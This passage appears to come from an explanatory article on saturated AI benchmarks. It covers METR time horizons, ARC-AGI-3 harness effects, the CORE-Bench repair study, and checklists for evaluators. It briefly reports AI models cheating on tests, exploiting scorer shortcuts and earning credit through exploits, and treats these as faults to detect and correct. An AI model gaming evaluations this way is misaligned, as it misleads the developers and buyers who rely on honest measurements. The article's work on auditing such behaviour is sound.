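These results were so uncertain partly because of cheating and partly because METR was running out of tasks that the systems usually failed. An evaluator needs both tasks the system usually fails and tasks it usually passes to estimate a time horizon. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks.

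METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a system passes three of five tasks, its true pass rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Running the same five tasks more times would hardly narrow that range.

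The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. The curve supports his objection. Using the example's slope from before any exploits counted as successes, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 3.5 hours and a 95% horizon of about 39 minutes. The test has far more tasks of those lengths than of 16 hours. A stricter success rate also suits buyers who need reliable work.

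But a stricter requirement makes the result depend more on broken tasks. If 5% of the short tasks reject correct solutions, no system can pass more than 95% of them without cheating, and the 95% horizon measures the quality of the tasks more than the system's ability. An evaluator who follows Marcus's suggestion should therefore audit the short tasks first.

METR has since added harder tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), covers public models' abilities in AI research and development. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but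 models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Adding tasks makes results harder to compare, because a change may come from the new tasks instead of the new models. METR (2026) faced this problem in January, when it introduced the version of the test later used on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had not rerun any model from before 2023, so it combined the old estimates for those models with new estimates for the rest. The combined trend had the same doubling time as the old one, 196 days. The best protection is to run several models on both versions, including models near the top, where the new tasks matter most.

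### Two scores for one model on one day

Evaluators also need to state the conditions of runs that involve no exploit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published together in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the system needs with the number people needed.

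The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between actions, and when the record of a game gets too long it condenses the record. The results below are from four of the six reasoning settings, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

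| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

The harness determines whether the benchmark looks saturated. In the Provider Adapter harness, every setting scores close to the maximum, so the benchmark can barely separate them. In the Standard harness, the best setting is still 37 points below the maximum.

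Two months earlier, OpenAI had argued for its own settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model scored 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed old messages. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its customers use.

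That is good advice for a customer choosing a product. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and argues that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. The model has to play the games in both harnesses, so neither is an exploit. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each with its harness.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is meaningless. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the gap between the models was about 55 points, not 92.

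### Repairing CORE-Bench

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wrote the most detailed study of what to do with a saturated benchmark, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They object to what they call "retire-and-replace", the habit of dropping a benchmark when its scores reach the top and building a harder one. They study CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks. In each task, an agent must reproduce results from a research paper, given the paper's code and data and only a short text file of guidance.

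The study began after Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers behind ImpossibleBench, reached almost the maximum score using Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness and correcting a few grading errors by hand. Nadgir and colleagues then reviewed the best agents' transcripts with the help of language models. They checked whether answers to failed tasks were actually right, whether agents that passed had really reproduced the paper and done the correct calculation, and, for all tasks, whether the agent could have read the answer from an existing file.

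The review found 15 errors, including wrong answers in the key and tasks that nobody could solve, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, so at least 44% of the benchmark had a fault. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems. The review covered successes as well as failures, so it avoided the bias of the audits that looked only at failed items.

The repaired version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. The researchers tested 20 combinations of model, setting and harness. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called CORE-Agent, scored 100%. Five others tied at 97.4%, or 38 of 39 tasks, even though the repair had removed the known shortcuts.

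This ranking partly overstates the saturation, because most of the agents with 97.4% are versions of GPT-5.4 with different settings. If we count only each model's best result, Claude Opus 4.5 is fifth with 89.7%, four tasks behind the leader, which passed all 39. If two equally good systems differed on four tasks, one of them would pass all four 12.5% of the time, so these two still count as tied, but 39 tasks are too few to rule out a sizeable gap.

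### Does saturation carry over to other fields?

Nadgir and colleagues also built a second set of 19 tasks, CORE-Bench OOD, to test whether agents had mastered this kind of work or only the original tasks. Ten of the new tasks come from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They tested 12 agents on the set, all using OpenAI's Codex CLI as the harness. Two scored 100%, two scored 94.7%, and the rest scored 89.5% or 84.2%. Since the top five were statistically indistinguishable, the researchers concluded that the saturation carries over to other fields.

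Their test could hardly have found a difference between the leader and the fifth agent. It comes from Akhtar and colleagues' study and replaces the number of tasks with its square root, so the 19 tasks count as about 4.4. When the leader has 100%, the test reports a difference only if the fifth agent scores below 53%. Even the less extreme coin-toss calculation would treat any score of 74% or more as tied with a perfect score.

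A better test of the claim is whether the same agents do worse in the new fields. The 12 agents passed 94.0% of the tasks on v1.1 and 90.8% on the new set. If they tend to fail the same tasks, the standard error of this 3-point drop could be as high as 7.6 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than 15 points. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 97.4% to 89.5% and the older GPT-5.1 rose from 87.2% to 94.7%, but with so few tasks both changes could easily be luck.

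The researchers' choice of tasks could also have raised the scores. They started with 30 tasks, then removed, edited and added some, which left 24. Then they examined the tasks that the 12 agents had failed, and removed five more because of errors. Each removal may have been justified, but a review of failures can't find tasks that the agents passed wrongly. The new set also left out the leader on v1.1, Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, though the researchers had used that agent to help select the tasks.

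The results make a collapse in the new fields unlikely. An agent with a true pass rate of 60% would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all 19 tasks, and two of the 12 agents passed them all. Showing that performance drops by less than about 5 points would require roughly 200 tasks in each set.

### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

Agents that tie on accuracy may differ in other ways, such as cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and one version of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4% on v1.1, but Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. For a buyer with thousands of papers to check, that saving matters more than getting one more of the 39 tasks right.

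The harness also made a large difference, which the total score would not have revealed. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting scored 94.9% in Codex CLI but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the harness in which Opus 4.6 scored 100%. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The total score also would not have revealed that agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found and fixed the cause of an error, compared with 67.8% when they abandoned the original code and wrote their own.

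The evidence on reliability is weaker. The researchers ran five agents five more times and found that the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Some of that is arithmetic, because a system with a 97% chance of passing each task gets the same result on two runs about 94% of the time, while one with an 85% chance does so about 75% of the time. A more useful finding is that the agents' stated confidence was almost useless. It averaged 32.1%, although they passed 93% of the time, and it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

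The study's last part tested whether agents help people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. The sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit and none with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did the work with no help after the initial set-up.

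The participants co-authored the study and knew when they were using an agent, which could have affected how fast they worked. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers for these papers, so they measured speed, not correctness. An agent that finished early by taking a shortcut would have looked helpful. The result is a good reason to run a larger study that has outside participants and a way to check their answers.

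### The case for retiring a benchmark

Nadgir and colleagues argue that retire-and-replace puts accuracy first and gives up the chance to study cost, reliability and other differences between agents. They also argue that some faults in a benchmark are hard to find until agents are good enough to run into them. A harder replacement should have the same problem. If its designers build it the same way, it may have as many shortcuts as the old benchmark, and nobody will notice them until agents are good enough to use them. Keeping the old benchmark long enough to find out how agents pass it would keep some of those shortcuts out of the replacement.

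There are also good reasons to stop using a benchmark. Running and maintaining it takes money and time that could go into tasks the leading systems still fail. Public benchmarks lose value over time through tuning and contamination. Nadgir and colleagues published their code, data and logs so that others could check the work, but that makes the tasks easier to learn.

Contamination affects measurements of speed, cost and reliability as well as accuracy. A system that has memorized an answer can produce it quickly, cheaply and every time. If two systems tie at 97% and one has memorized half the tasks, that system will probably look more efficient and reliable. A saturated benchmark is therefore useful for comparing cost and reliability only if systems score about as well on fresh tasks.

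The study's evidence for keeping benchmarks is also narrower than its conclusion. The comparison of people with and without agents used 20 other papers that didn't have to come from CORE-Bench, so researchers could run the same experiment after retiring the benchmark. The findings about cost and harnesses do depend on CORE-Bench, and they justify keeping it to study cost and harnesses but not to rank the leaders by accuracy. Nadgir and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

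Sometimes it is better to measure something else. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September using five tasks related to AI research. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested conceptual reasoning. Five tasks are too few to give a precise success rate, but evaluators can examine the work on each one closely.

Records of real work are another option. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into time horizons and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But the gap is large enough to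 justify testing whether success on tidy, self-contained tasks carries over to ordinary work before assuming it does.

### Choosing what to do

The table collects the checks from all the earlier sections. If a benchmark fits several rows, faults in the items and the scorer come first, because repairing them can change which systems lead and whether they tie.

| Findings | What to do with the benchmark | What to do with earlier scores |
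|---|---|---|
| The leaders differ by more than chance, and the other checks find little wrong | Keep it, and repeat the checks when stronger systems appear | Keep them |
| The leaders tie, but the interval allows a gap that would matter | Add items of similar difficulty | Keep them, but don't rank the leaders |
| The leaders tie well below the ceiling, and the items are sound | Keep it, since a new kind of system may do better | Keep them |
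| The leaders tie near the ceiling, and their scores hold on fresh items | Add harder items, or retire it from rankings and use it to compare cost and reliability | Keep them as evidence of skill at these tasks |
| Many items are broken | Repair them and publish a new version | Rescore the saved answers, or rerun the systems if the instructions changed |
| An attack earns credit, but few real runs used the exploit | Patch the scorer and attack it again | Correct the affected runs and publish the reviewers' error rates |
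| Many successes came from one exploit | Block it and rerun all the leading systems | Give the range from the failure and success rules, and withdraw the ranking |
| Scores fall on fresh items of the same difficulty | Replace the items and keep the new ones private | Stop using them to compare systems |
| The result depends heavily on the harness | Report each harness separately | Compare only scores from the same harness |
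| Scores are high and honest, but the systems do poorly in real use | Measure the real work | Limit the claim to the tasks tested |

The limits in these rows, such as how many broken items count as "many", depend on the decision the score will inform. Ten broken items in 500 could reverse the order of two leading systems one point apart, but would hardly affect a choice between systems scoring 90% and 60%.

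### What to publish with a score

Readers can apply the table only if evaluators publish enough information. A score should come with:

- the version of the benchmark, the number of items and the estimated ceiling
- the model, its settings, the harness, the tools and internet access it had, the number of attempts and the cost
- the result on each item, so that others can make paired comparisons
- the interval around the score and the method used to calculate it
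- the scores of a do-nothing agent and other simple baselines
- the hack rate, with the model that attacked the scorer and the effort it made
- the number of runs that attempted an exploit and the number that earned credit from one, with the detector's error rates
- the rule for scoring those runs, and the scores under both the failure and success rules
- each strategy's share of the successes, with the definitions used to sort them
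- the score after blocking the main exploit, or on fresh items
- who ran the evaluation, who paid for it and who could approve or change the text
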